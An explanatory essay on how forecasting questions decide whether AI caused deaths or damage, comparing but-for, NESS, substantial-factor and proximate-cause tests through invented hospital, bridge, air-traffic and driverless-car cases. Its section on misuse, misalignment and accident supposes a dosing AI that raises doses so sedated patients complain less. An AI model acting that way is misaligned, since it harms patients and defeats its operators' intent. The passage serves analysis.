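# Attributing deaths and damage to AI in forecasting questions

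## What a question about AI-caused harm has to settle

A forecasting question is a question about the future. People give probabilities for the possible answers, and someone decides which answer is correct once the facts are in. Several public platforms run such questions. Metaculus collects probabilities from thousands of forecasters and scores each of them when the outcome is known. Manifold is a prediction market, where users bet play money on the outcome. AI is a popular subject on both, and one group of questions is about how likely AI is to kill a given number of people, or do a given amount of damage, by a given date.

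A question about AI-caused harm has resolution criteria below its headline, which specify the outcomes that make it resolve Yes, No or otherwise. The resolver is the person, panel or platform that applies these criteria to what happened. Sometimes this is easy. Metaculus once asked whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate fell below 5% and the question resolved No. Government statisticians had already defined and measured unemployment, so the resolver only had to look up a number.

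There is no comparable official figure for deaths from AI. In June 2025 a user submitted *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), a question covering the next ten years, to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting site. Its only description was a link to a CNN article. "Will AI cause 100 deaths?" has the same form, and no resolver could settle it as written.

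### A hospital at night

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to suggest drug doses. The system recommends ten times the right dose, and a tired nurse approves the order. Someone had switched off the alarm that would have caught the error, and patients die. Nobody disputes these facts, but a resolver who has only the question to go on still has to make six decisions.

1. Is the dosing system AI? Some dose calculators apply a handful of fixed rules; others are large models that read the whole patient record. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is a market on events that kill 100 people or do equivalent damage, with each death priced at $10 million. Its author leaves out ordinary software bugs and simple narrow-purpose models, such as those that recognise speech. A system that does nothing but suggest doses might fall at this hurdle.

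2. Was it a cause? The same author wants an incident that would not have happened without the AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cast its net wider. According to techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024), its draft definition of an AI incident takes in harm to which a system's development, use or malfunction leads "directly or indirectly". The hospital deaths fit that easily, and so would a great deal else.

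3. Was it cause enough? The nurse contributed too, as did whoever silenced the alarm. In a question by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, which Manifold hosts as *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, the AI must be the primary cause. Carlini counts the collapse of a bridge that an AI designed and no human reviewed, and contrasts it with a design that a human engineer did review. The nurse's approval looks like a review, if a poor one.

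4. Did anyone intend the harm? In the story nobody did, and under some criteria that alone decides the matter.

5. Who says so? The hospital, the manufacturer, the coroner and the newspapers may each tell it differently. For Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* the finding must come from an official report or from a major news organisation that credibly reports one.

6. By when, and over what span? Patients may die in December and the inquiry may report two years later. One night on one ward will hardly kill 100 people, but the same fault across many hospitals might do so in a year. A commenter on Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable* deaths raised almost this case, asking whether medical errors by AI over months or years would be enough. Under the $1 billion question they would not, because only a single event counts. The author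 of Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* a million deaths adds up separate incidents if they fall within 365 days.

*Systematizing Epistemics*, a post on principles for resolving forecasts, describes two ways to handle these decisions. A question writer can specify the details up front, or state principles and a procedure for filling in the details as needed. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* strongly favor specifying the details up front. They tell writers to leave little room for discretion, and staff normally reject a question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. An inquiry into a hospital death will usually take longer, though Metaculus makes exceptions for important questions.

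Resolution criteria need to be this strict to be fair to forecasters. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. If two people read them carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast is also less useful, because its contributors were answering different questions. When a question can't be resolved as written, Metaculus marks it Ambiguous or Annulled, and nobody gets a score. A question resolves Ambiguous if the facts are too uncertain, as they would be if the hospital lost its dosing logs and the witnesses disagreed. It is Annulled if the facts are clear but the question is poorly specified, for instance if everyone knew what happened on the ward but the criteria didn't specify how to treat recommendations that a human had approved.

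### Misuse, misalignment and accident

In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. In misalignment, an AI system pursues something its developers and operators did not intend. In an accident, neither a person nor the AI system aims at the harm that results.

The hospital story, as told, is an accident. If an intruder had instructed the system to issue lethal doses, it would be misuse. If the system had learned in training that heavily sedated patients complain less, and had raised doses to keep complaints down, it would be misalignment. The dose, the approval, the silent alarm and the deaths could be the same in all three versions, so a resolver who must tell them apart needs evidence about intentions and training that a death certificate doesn't contain.

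Question writers draw these lines in very different places. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, a 2026 question with a threshold of $100 million in damage, counts a system as out of control if it operates in ways its developers did not intend. No developer intends a tenfold dose, so a plain malfunction could qualify. For misaligned behaviour, Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* requires unambiguous evidence that the system acted maliciously and intentionally, towards goals beyond those its users or developers had given it. The hospital system clearly fails this test. The same list has a separate entry for deaths from medical AI, but it excludes user error, and a defender of the manufacturer would blame the nurse. The alarm matters more for the rogue-AI question, which excludes incidents whose operators knew of the risk and ignored it. Switching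 off an alarm is at least some evidence that they did.

The distinction matters to readers of forecasts because each kind of harm calls for a different remedy. A developer can counter misuse by restricting access and watching for suspicious requests. Misalignment calls for developers to change how they train and test a system, or not to deploy it. A hospital that wants fewer accidents needs hard limits on doses, alarms that staff do not want to silence, and rested nurses. Hoffmann (2025) argues in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that prevention may be falling short because people understand too little about how the harm comes about. The experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise pointed to several responses: stronger controls, enforced rules and, for some cross-border risks, international coordination.

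A single probability for all AI harm combines errors with deliberate attacks, although a safety inspector can help prevent errors but can do little about attackers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often had in mind both errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

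### Cause, responsibility and blame

Causation concerns what brought the deaths about. Legal responsibility concerns who has to answer for them. Blame also depends on what that party knew, or should have known, at the time.

In law, causing harm and being responsible for it are often separate. Gardner's *Causation in the Law* explains that a person may have to answer for what an employee, an animal or a machine did without having contributed to it. Lawyers say that such a person "bears the risk". The hospital might be responsible in this way for what both the nurse and the dosing system did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* adds that causing harm is not enough for legal responsibility either, and that modern law holds only human beings and bodies such as companies and states responsible. An AI system that causes deaths therefore cannot be legally responsible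 for them.

That is a problem for Carlini's question, in which the primary cause "could be thought of as who is legally (or morally) at fault". Taken literally, the legal half of this test would never identify an AI as the cause. Carlini plainly means something looser, because he counts at-fault deaths from self-driving cars. Presumably the car counts as at fault if a human driver would have been. This works for cars, but it is much less clear whose role a dosing system takes when it only makes recommendations.

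The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern quantify the same distinctions in *Responsibility and Blame*. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

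Suppose the wrong recommendation, the approval and the silent alarm were all needed to kill the hospital patients. Removing any one of them would have saved the patients, so N is zero for each and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The degrees do not add up to a fixed total, and here they do not help a resolver who has to name a primary cause.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the agent could have expected beforehand, given what the agent knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the men knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, suppose the nurse had reason to think that one recommendation in 1,000 was dangerously wrong, and that the alarm was off on one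 night in 100, independently of the recommendation. Her degree of blame is then 1 in 100,000, although her degree of responsibility is 1. If she had known from a notice on the ward that the alarm was off, her degree of blame would be 1 in 1,000. Both measures leave out intentions by design, so they cannot be used to distinguish misuse from accident.

The 1,000-deaths question mixes these ideas. Its title is about whether AI will be "blamed", but its criteria require AI to be "a primary cause" and allow that humans "may share responsibility". After a large enough version of the hospital disaster, an inquiry could find that the dosing system was the main cause and that the hospital company was legally responsible, while the press blamed the nurses. A forecaster who went by the title would lean towards No, while one who went by the criteria would lean towards Yes. To prevent this kind of conflict,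 Metaculus tells its writers to make the title and criteria match.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check for vague questions with the clarity test, which Ronald Howard, a pioneer of the field, presented in *Decision Analysis* (1988). A question passes if a clairvoyant who knew every future fact, including every newspaper report and instrument reading, could answer it without asking what it means.

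"Will AI cause 100 deaths?" fails the clairvoyant test because a clairvoyant who knew the exact dose a patient received and when the nurse approved it would still have to ask what counts as AI and what counts as causing. Metaculus gives a similar question, "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", as an example of one that does not clearly pass the test, and advises writers to replace such questions with several specific, testable ones. A writer could ask, for example, "Will a coroner or safety regulator publish a finding before 2030 that names a machine-learning system as a cause of at least 100 deaths?", which the clairvoyant could answer by reading the findings.

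Better definitions will not fix every clause. Suppose the criteria require that the deaths would not have happened without the AI. The clairvoyant sees everything that will ever happen, but this clause depends on what would have happened to the same patients in the same ward if the hospital had not had the AI system. Howard later described his clairvoyant as having perfect knowledge of events but no judgment, and deciding what would have happened requires judgment.

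Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, shows where the missing facts enter. Philosophers usually read "if A were the case, B would be true" as a claim about the closest world to ours in which A holds. Halpern builds that world out of equations. Let R be 1 if the system recommends the tenfold dose, N be 1 if the nurse approves the order, S be 1 if the alarm is silent, and D be 1 if the patients die. If all three conditions are needed, then

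D = min(R, N, S).

On the night of the deaths, every variable equals 1. If we set R to 0 and leave the rest alone, D becomes 0, which means the patients would have lived without the bad recommendation.

But setting R to 0 describes a hospital whose AI recommended a safe dose. In a hospital with no AI, the tired nurse might have worked out the dose by hand. Let H be 1 if she would have misplaced the decimal point and ordered the same tenfold dose. Deaths in that hospital follow D = min(H, N, S), so if H is 1 the patients still die. No log records H, because nobody did the calculation by hand. The counterfactual baseline is whatever we assume in place of the AI, and in this case whether the AI caused the deaths depends on it.

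Under Halpern's definition, A is a cause of B only relative to a given model, and he accepts that people who agree on the definition may disagree about which model fits the world. He sees this as a virtue because he thinks the choice of model is what they should be arguing about. This helps forecasters less, since they have to guess which model a resolver will choose years later.

Some question writers try to avoid the problem. The 2025 incidents list leaves out whether an event could have happened without AI, because judging this would take "unreasonable amounts of speculation", and requires only official confirmation that AI was directly involved. A resolver can check that, but the hospital deaths would then count even if the nurse would have made the same mistake without AI. The Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred,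 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025, and it resolved No in January 2025. A clairvoyant could look up whether people made that attribution, once the writer had defined "widely". But attribution is a proxy, and as *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out, a proxy is useful only as far as it matches what the asker cares about. It is a poor match for the hospital deaths, because a manufacturer facing lawsuits has a strong incentive to emphasize the nurse's role. Anyone who wants to know how the AI affected those patients has to describe how the hospital would have operated without it.

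## Asking whether the harm would have happened without the AI

The usual way to make that comparison is the but-for test, under which X caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without X. Courts use this test routinely, and so do many forecasting questions about AI, often without the words "but for".

### The test in four steps

A resolver first defines the event. "The patients died" is too broad, because they would eventually have died without the AI too. "These patients died of an overdose that night" is about right. Including the exact minute of death would make the description too narrow, because a colleague who delayed the nurse by chatting would also pass the test.

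Next, the resolver has to decide how much of the AI to remove from the imagined scenario. In the hospital example, this could be the single bad recommendation, the whole dosing system, or every AI system in the building.

The third step is to choose the counterfactual baseline. In the hospital, this could be the nurse's own arithmetic or a night pharmacist hired with the money saved. Courts hearing negligence claims stay closer to the real events and remove only the defendant's unreasonable conduct, according to CALI's *Negligence*, a casebook chapter for law students. By analogy, the dosing system would still run that night but would recommend the right dose.

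The last step is to compare the two versions of events. If the patients live in the second version, whatever was removed was a cause of their deaths.

The choice of what to remove matters most when the AI's mistake was a failure to act. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a nurse practitioner had failed to diagnose blood clots in a patient's lungs, and the patient later died of the disease that followed. The jury found the nurse negligent but decided that her negligence had not caused the death. A defence expert had testified that the disease was already so advanced that an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing. If an AI system had missed the clots and a resolver imagined the case without it, nobody would read the scan and the clots would still be missed, so the AI could never count as a cause of harm from something it overlooked. The comparison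 only makes sense if a doctor or a working system takes the AI's place.

### Several drugs in one death

The best-known modern statement of the test in American criminal law is in the US Supreme Court's decision in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died in April 2010 after a binge that included marijuana, oxycodone and heroin. Marcus Burrage had sold him the heroin. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years for a dealer if death "results from" the use of the drug, and the Court had to decide whether Banka's death resulted from the heroin.

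Two medical experts testified that they had found several drugs in Banka's body and that heroin had contributed to his death. Neither could say that he would have lived without the heroin, although one thought his death would have been far less likely. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage was sentenced to 20 years.

The Supreme Court reversed. It held that "results from" in ordinary English means that the death would not have happened otherwise. A cause can pass this test even if it was fatal only in combination with other factors. Poison given to a man already weakened by several diseases is a but-for cause of his death if he would have survived without the poison. The Court also explained that a baseball team's 1–0 win results from its first batter's home run, but a 5–2 win does not, even though the home run contributed to the score.

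The government had proposed a looser rule, under which a drug would count if it contributed to a mixture that was a but-for cause of death. The Court asked how large the contribution would have to be. Justice Scalia wondered whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50 percent more likely, then added, "Fifteen percent? Five? Who knows," as quoted by Courthouse News.

In this case, the medical examiner described heroin and three other drugs as "contributing". On the same evidence, a question about deaths to which heroin "contributed" would resolve Yes, but a question about deaths that would not have happened without heroin could not. If an inquiry into an AI disaster describes the AI as "contributing", the resolver of a question with a but-for clause still has to decide whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

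The civil law has a similar rule. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements. Section 26 of its third Restatement of Torts, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*, treats conduct as a factual cause of any harm that would not have happened without it.

A harm can have any number of but-for causes, though people often assume it can have only one. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court made this point in response to the family's argument that, with several possible causes, none could be "the" but-for cause. So under this test, the nurse's role in the harm doesn't rule out the dosing system as a cause.

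### How question writers and record keepers use it

The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) applies the test to near-extinction. The fall in population counts if it would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI in the year before. By late 2025, 76 forecasters had put the chance of this at 2%.

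This question came out of a study at the Forecasting Research Institute, where *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) had defined the same outcome as requiring AI to be "a proximate cause". A lawyer would treat that as a different requirement, since a but-for cause may be too remote to be a proximate one. So the two groups of forecasters were answering slightly different questions.

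The same study turned interviews with experts into 75 forecasting questions. One of them, HS40, reflects a worry that companies relying on AI would do damage on the scale of a major oil spill and then carry on. It resolves "yes" only if a company worth at least $1 billion, or with that much revenue, causes at least $10 billion in damage or 1,000 deaths by 2045, and a panel of experts concludes that this would not have occurred without the AI systems the company used. A second disaster of the same general type must also follow within five years. The panel provides a clear way to resolve the question, but the criteria don't specify what its members should imagine in place of the AI.

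The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harm involving AI, uses a milder version of this test. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to include an event if the harm probably would not have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI. The AI need not be the sole or dominant cause, but it must play a part in the harm itself. For example, if a company's AI project leaks employee data because somebody set the file permissions wrongly, editors would exclude the event.

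Two differences in these wordings could change a result. One is how sure the resolver has to be. Suppose a disaster would have had a 20% chance of happening without AI. It probably would not have happened, so it passes the database's test. But few people would call a 20% chance "extremely unlikely", so it would fail the extinction question's test. (How to estimate such a chance, the probability of causation, is a subject of its own.)

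The other difference is how closely the imagined harm has to match the real one. A fraudster might empty a pensioner's account by phoning in a clone of her grandson's voice, when he would otherwise have used a forged letter. Under a strict test of the loss, the AI made no difference, because she would have lost the money either way. But the call is different enough from a letter that an editor could reasonably include the case. That suits an archive, which records allegations without ruling on each one. The wording "in substantially the same way" matters more in a question with a threshold of 1,000 deaths, because it would count deaths caused by an attacker who used AI to aim his drones but also had a truck bomb ready.

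### Two causes, each enough alone

The but-for test gives a strange result when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. The classic case is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* (1920). Jacob Anderson claimed that in August 1918 a locomotive started a bog fire near his land that smouldered until October, then flared up and burned his property. The railway pointed to other fires, of unknown origin, that the wind was driving towards him that day. If the bog fire and the other fires would each have destroyed the property on their own, neither was a but-for cause, so under the test nothing caused the damage.

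The Minnesota court rejected this. It held that a railway whose fire was "a material element" in the destruction could not escape liability by showing that the fire had joined another. Anderson kept his award of $2,162.83. In *Burrage*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide how to treat this kind of case, because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

In an example from Halpern, lightning and an arsonist's match both reach a forest. If either is enough to start a fire, the equation is F = max(L, M), where F, L and M are 1 if the fire, lightning and match occur and 0 if they don't. When L and M are both 1, setting just one of them to 0 leaves F at 1, so neither is a but-for cause. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, the equation becomes F = min(L, M), and each is a but-for cause. The lightning and the match are the same in both cases, so the resolver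 has to know how wet the wood was to tell whether the fire would have happened without one of them.

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a fix, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces his idea to earlier work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie. In the fuller version given in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), a condition is a cause if some set of conditions that actually existed was sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without that condition.

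Suppose an AI controller wrongly disconnects the only power line into a city on a very hot afternoon, at the same instant that lightning destroys the line. The air conditioning stops, there is no backup power, and 150 people die. Under the but-for test, neither the AI's command nor the lightning caused the deaths, because the other would have cut the power anyway.

Under the NESS test, the resolver looks for a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm and doesn't include the lightning. The command, the heat and the lack of backup power form such a set. Without the command, the other two are not sufficient, because the line would have kept the air conditioning on. The command is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the lightning. The controller's routine report to its operators that afternoon is not a cause, because any sufficient set that includes it would still be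 sufficient without it.

If the lightning had struck five minutes after the command, only the command would be a cause, because a set that includes the lightning also needs a working line for it to knock out, and by then there wasn't one. The AI would still not be a cause of the deaths under the but-for test, since the city would have lost power five minutes later anyway, unless the resolver defined the event so narrowly that five minutes mattered.

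Halpern objects that definitions like the NESS test depend on words such as "sufficient", which readers have to interpret for themselves. For example, readers could disagree about whether the command, the heat and the lack of backup power were sufficient if the victims could have walked to a cooled library. He prefers equations, which force everyone to write down their assumptions. Wright and Puppe (2016) argue in *Causation* that the but-for test is only a special case of the NESS test, and that it works when no second cause would have been enough. They separate causation from the question of whether a defendant should pay for harm that would almost certainly have happened anyway. A question writer could make the same distinction, since the AI helped cause the blackout but left the city no worse off.

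Most question writers won't want to put a theory of sufficient sets in their criteria. They can get nearly the same result from the one-sentence rule in Section 27 of the Restatement: if several acts happen together, and each would have been a but-for cause without the others, each counts as a cause. The Massachusetts court considers such cases exceedingly rare, and that is surely right for house fires. They may be less rare with AI, because many firms can run copies of the same model and the copies can fail together.

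Suppose two trading firms use the same model, and both copies start selling on the same morning. Either firm's sales alone would have caused $10 billion in damage. HS40 removes only one company's AI, so a panel would have to find, for each firm, that the damage would have happened without its AI. A question that removes all AI at once would resolve Yes. A clause like section 27 is therefore more necessary in questions about harm by "a company's AI" than in questions about harm by AI in general.

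### Distant causes, and AI in everything

The but-for test can also count too many things as causes. In the Supreme Court's baseball example, the victory also depended on the league's decision to schedule the game. Likewise, suppose a navigation app sends a driver down a different street, where a tree falls on her car and kills her. The death passes the test because she would have lived without the app, but nobody who asks about the dangers of AI has such a death in mind.

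Courts deal with this by requiring that a defendant be a proximate cause of the harm as well as a but-for cause. The Restatement now discusses proximate cause under the heading "scope of liability". Wright and Puppe list the main reasons for cutting off responsibility, among them a highly unexpected later cause and a harm that did not come from the risk that made the conduct wrong. The driver's death would be excluded for the second reason, because falling trees are not what makes a navigation app dangerous.

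Question writers have used shorter criteria instead of this test. The extinction question uses a one-year limit and the word "substantial". Manifold's question on 1,000 deaths requires the AI to be directly involved in the operational chain of events, for instance by controlling a vehicle or giving a go-ahead that people follow. It excludes diffuse effects, such as a recommender system worsening mental health in general, unless an investigation attributes a countable number of deaths primarily to that system.

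A time limit is easy to check, but it can exclude important help from AI and include trivial help. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen, stored it for 18 months and released it without further help from AI, the extinction question would have to resolve No. An AI system that booked the terrorists' flights the week before the release would fall within the limit, and only the word "substantial" would exclude it.

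The problem grows as AI spreads. A ferry that sinks in 2035 might have a timetable set by one AI system, tickets priced by another so that the boat was full, and engine software partly written by a third. If any one of the three had been missing, the boat would not have sunk at that hour with those passengers. A resolver who defines the event this narrowly will find an AI cause for almost every disaster, just as one could find an electrical cause for almost every factory accident today.

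Under a but-for test, a forecast can rise as AI becomes involved in more accidents, even if the danger to people stays the same. Suppose a country averages five accidents a year that kill at least 100 people, and AI changes neither their number nor their severity. If AI is a but-for cause of 2% of them, an average of 0.1 accidents a year qualify. If accidents happen independently of each other, the chance of at least one qualifying accident in a given year is 1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 10%. If AI becomes a but-for cause of half of them, the average rises to 2.5 and the chance rises to 1 − e<sup>−2.5</sup>, or about 92%.

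Defining the event more broadly helps here. If the resolver asks whether a crowded ferry would have sunk that winter without AI, the ticket prices and the timetable probably stop mattering, while faulty engine software might still count. But the more widely AI is used, the harder it is to imagine the world without it. A shipping company that had never used AI might have had different boats, routes and crews. It is more practical to imagine removing one AI system at a time and to specify what would have done its job.

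### A fleet that kills fewer people than human drivers

The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. Suppose driverless cars cover 100 billion miles with 3 deaths per billion miles, or 300 deaths in all. Human drivers would have had 12 deaths per billion miles on the same trips, or 1,200 in all. The AI would count as causing 300 deaths if the baseline is no trips, but as preventing 900 if the baseline is human drivers.

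Both answers can be right, even when both use a human driver as the baseline. Let *s* be the number of people who would have died whoever was driving, such as a passenger whose car is crushed by a runaway truck. In a crash-by-crash count, the AI caused 300 − *s* deaths, because those people would have lived with a human driver. It also prevented 1,200 − *s* deaths. The difference is 900 whatever *s* is. If *s* is 100, the fleet caused 200 deaths and prevented 1,100.

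The result changes with the baseline. Cheap driverless taxis might lead people to travel more. If a fifth of the trips would not have happened otherwise, human drivers would have covered only 80 billion miles and had 960 deaths, so the fleet prevented 660 deaths on balance. If three quarters of the trips were new, human drivers would have had 300 deaths over the remaining 25 billion miles, the same number as the fleet, so the fleet prevented none on balance.

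| What stands in for the AI | Effect of the fleet |
|---|---|
| No trip, judged crash by crash | Up to 300 deaths caused |
| The same software without its error, judged crash by crash | Only the deaths due to the error |
| A human driver, judged crash by crash | 300 − *s* deaths caused |
| Human drivers on all the same trips, comparing totals | 900 deaths prevented |
| Human drivers, with a fifth of the trips never made, comparing totals | 660 deaths prevented |

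A question with a threshold of 100 deaths very likely resolves Yes under the first row and resolves No under the last two. The second row is closest to what a court would do in a negligence case, and it requires investigating each crash.

A user asked the creator of Manifold's 1,000-deaths question whether a large driverless fleet would count if it was statistically safer than people but its deaths eventually reached 1,000. The creator answered yes in December 2025, but didn't expect many such deaths. The criteria still require that the deaths be blamed on the AI system. At 3 deaths per billion miles, the fleet above would reach 1,000 deaths after about 333 billion miles. Human drivers would have had 4,000 deaths over the same distance, so the question could resolve Yes even though the fleet had saved 3,000 lives.

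There is a good case for this ruling. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow and she dies, the software caused her death, even if it saved lives elsewhere. Her death is also recorded in a crash report, whereas nobody can name the people the fleet saved, and their number depends on an estimate of how humans would have driven the same roads. On the other hand, a count of deaths caused keeps growing with mileage, however safe the cars are, and will eventually pass any threshold. Forecasting that count is mostly forecasting how popular driverless cars will be. A regulator deciding whether to allow them needs the comparison of totals.

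HS40's criteria allow different assumptions about what would have happened without the AI, and leave the choice to its panel. Suppose the fleet belongs to one large company and has had 1,000 deaths. The panel could assume that the company would have had no cars on the road without its AI, and find that the deaths would not have occurred. Or it could assume that the company would have been an ordinary taxi firm with human drivers and 4,000 deaths, in which case it could hardly blame the AI for the 1,000.

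## Tests that ask how much the AI contributed

The but-for test doesn't measure how much a cause contributed. Both a poisoner and a navigation app that sends a driver under a falling tree pass it. Question writers who want to separate large contributions from small ones use words such as "substantial", "proximate", "primary" and "sole". Lawyers have argued about most of these words for a century, and each one requires a resolver to make a different kind of judgment.

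Three invented disasters help to compare these tests. In the first, the unreviewed bridge, an AI system designs a road bridge and makes one steel plate too thin. Nobody reviews the design, a contractor builds it, and two years later the bridge collapses in rush-hour traffic. In the second, the reviewed bridge, the plate is just as thin, but an engineer who knows that the system makes mistakes checks and signs the drawings without noticing the error.

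In the repeated instruction case, an AI system in an air-traffic control room recommends a descent that takes one airliner into the path of another. The controller reads the instruction out, the pilots obey, and the planes collide. The controller's radar screen showed the conflict, but he had only a few seconds to notice it. We assume that competent people working without the AI would have avoided all three disasters, so the AI's error is always a but-for cause.

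### Substantial factor

A substantial factor is a cause that contributed enough to matter, though it need not be the largest or only one. The phrase comes from American injury law. *430. Causation*, a California jury instruction copied on the website of the law firm California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer, quotes Section 431 of the second Restatement of Torts. Under that section, negligent conduct is a legal cause of harm if it is a substantial factor in bringing about the harm and no other rule excuses it.

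Section 432 adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the harm would have happened anyway. It makes an exception for two forces that were each enough alone, such as the merging fires in the Minnesota railway case. Section 433 lists what to weigh:

- how many other factors contributed, and how strongly
- whether the conduct set off a force that was still at work when the harm occurred, or only created a situation that was harmless until something else disturbed it
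- how much time had passed

The thin plate easily qualifies because it was carrying the load when it tore and little else contributed. The engineer's signature on the reviewed bridge makes no difference if a resolver follows Justia's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, a California instruction under which defendants can't escape responsibility just because another person was also a substantial factor. The best evidence would be an engineering analysis of the collapse or, for the collision, the system's logs and the control room's recordings.

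Resolvers can still disagree about how much is substantial. The model jury instruction in Massachusetts requires "a material and important ingredient in causing the harm". California requires much less. According to the law firm's notes, even a very minor force can qualify there, and in one asbestos case, *Rutherford*, the court upheld a verdict against a company with a 1.2 percent share of the fault. If an inquiry attributed a few percent of a disaster to an AI, resolvers could give opposite answers to the same question depending on which state's standard they applied.

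The American Law Institute dropped the phrase "substantial factor" from its third Restatement. Justice Kafker, who wrote the Massachusetts court's opinion in *Doull v. Foster*, explains that it did so because the test can be too strict or too lenient. A cause that was necessary for the harm may not look "substantial", and jurors who see serious negligence may not ask whether it made any difference. The phrase also mixes a question of fact, whether the harm would have happened anyway, with a judgment about which causes deserve legal attention. For example, H2O's *Restatement Second, Section 433, On Substantial Factor*, a page in an online casebook, presents the phrase as the test for proximate cause, a use the Institute never intended.

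Weigand, the lawyer who defended the nurse practitioner in that case, had written an article urging restraint in using the substantial factor test. He cites the scholar Dan Dobbs, who called it "not so much a test as an incantation." The test also has defenders. A concurring judge in *Doull* thought that Massachusetts courts had used it successfully for years. Robertson (2009) argues that a Restatement probably should not lightly discard a well-established doctrine, although he complained in 1997 that the second Restatement used "substantial factor" in three senses.

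Robertson's argument is weaker for forecasting questions. In court, a judge explains the phrase to the jury, and a higher court can correct the judge. Forecasters have only the question text, so a question writer who uses "substantial" needs to add a threshold or some examples.

### Proximate cause

A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm, in law or common sense, to be considered responsible for it. In Massachusetts, the harm must fall within the foreseeable risk that made the conduct negligent. The Restatement's newer term, "scope of liability", is clearer because "proximate" suggests closeness in time. An error in a bridge's design can be a proximate cause of its collapse years later, because the risk of collapse is what makes careless bridge design negligent.

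A resolver would need evidence of what people could foresee when they deployed the system, such as safety analyses, manuals, warnings and reports of earlier incidents. If the supplier's safety analysis listed conflicting descents as a hazard, the collision is clearly within the risk.

Two resolvers could agree on all of this evidence and still disagree about the answer. Kafker describes this part of causation as a matter of policy and pragmatic judgment. According to *Proximate Cause Explained*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, legal realists go further and think that calling someone a proximate cause of harm just means holding them legally responsible for it.

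Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, starts from the injury and traces its causes backwards until the nearer ones account for all the responsibility. He then excludes any earlier causes, however short the chain is.

In the collision, this means starting with the controller. If he had a clear screen and plenty of time, his failure might make him solely responsible, and the AI would not be a proximate cause. If he had only a few seconds and the system had been right all year, some responsibility would pass to the company that supplied or installed it, because the law does not hold an AI responsible for anything. The question text should specify whether the supplier's responsibility makes the AI a proximate cause.

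The Forecasting Research Institute's study of extinction caused by AI leaves this open. Besides "a proximate cause", McCaslin and colleagues use the phrase "the direct or proximate cause", and they explain it with the same but-for test and one-year limit as the Metaculus question. This makes the two questions much more similar than the phrase "a proximate cause" suggests. They don't mention foreseeable risk, which is what a lawyer would mainly look for, and their time limit would exclude a bridge that collapses two years after an AI designed it.

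### "A primary cause" and "the primary cause"

A resolver who has to identify a primary cause must rank the causes, usually by relying on an official report that ranks them. The result can depend on how the resolver groups the causes. Suppose an inquiry into the collision assigns 40% of the responsibility to the AI's instruction, 35% to the controller and 25% to managers who had cut staff. (Accident inquiries rarely give percentages, but juries often do when they divide fault.) The AI's instruction is the largest single cause, but if the resolver groups the controller and managers together as human error, the human share is 60% and the AI is no longer the primary cause.

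The wording "a primary cause" avoids some of this trouble, because several causes can be primary. If the AI contributed 40% and the controller 35%, both could reasonably count as primary causes.

One question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* asks whether a catastrophe that shrinks the human population by at least 10% within five years would be due to an AI failure. To count, the catastrophe must result "principally from the deployment" of AI. A 40% contribution from AI could be enough if "principally" means "more than from anything else", but the contribution would have to be above 50% if it means "mostly".

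The Manifold question about 1,000 deaths, which draws on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's description of loss of life, uses both "a" and "the". Its second condition requires the AI to be "a primary cause" and "not just a minor factor". Its third requires that a report not attribute "the primary cause" solely to human error or to the failure of non-AI equipment. If the inquiry named the AI's instruction and the controller's failure as two primary causes, the AI would meet both conditions. If it named the controller's failure as the primary cause and the AI's instruction as another main cause, the AI would arguably meet the second condition but not the third. The market's creator or moderators would then have to make a good-faith judgment.

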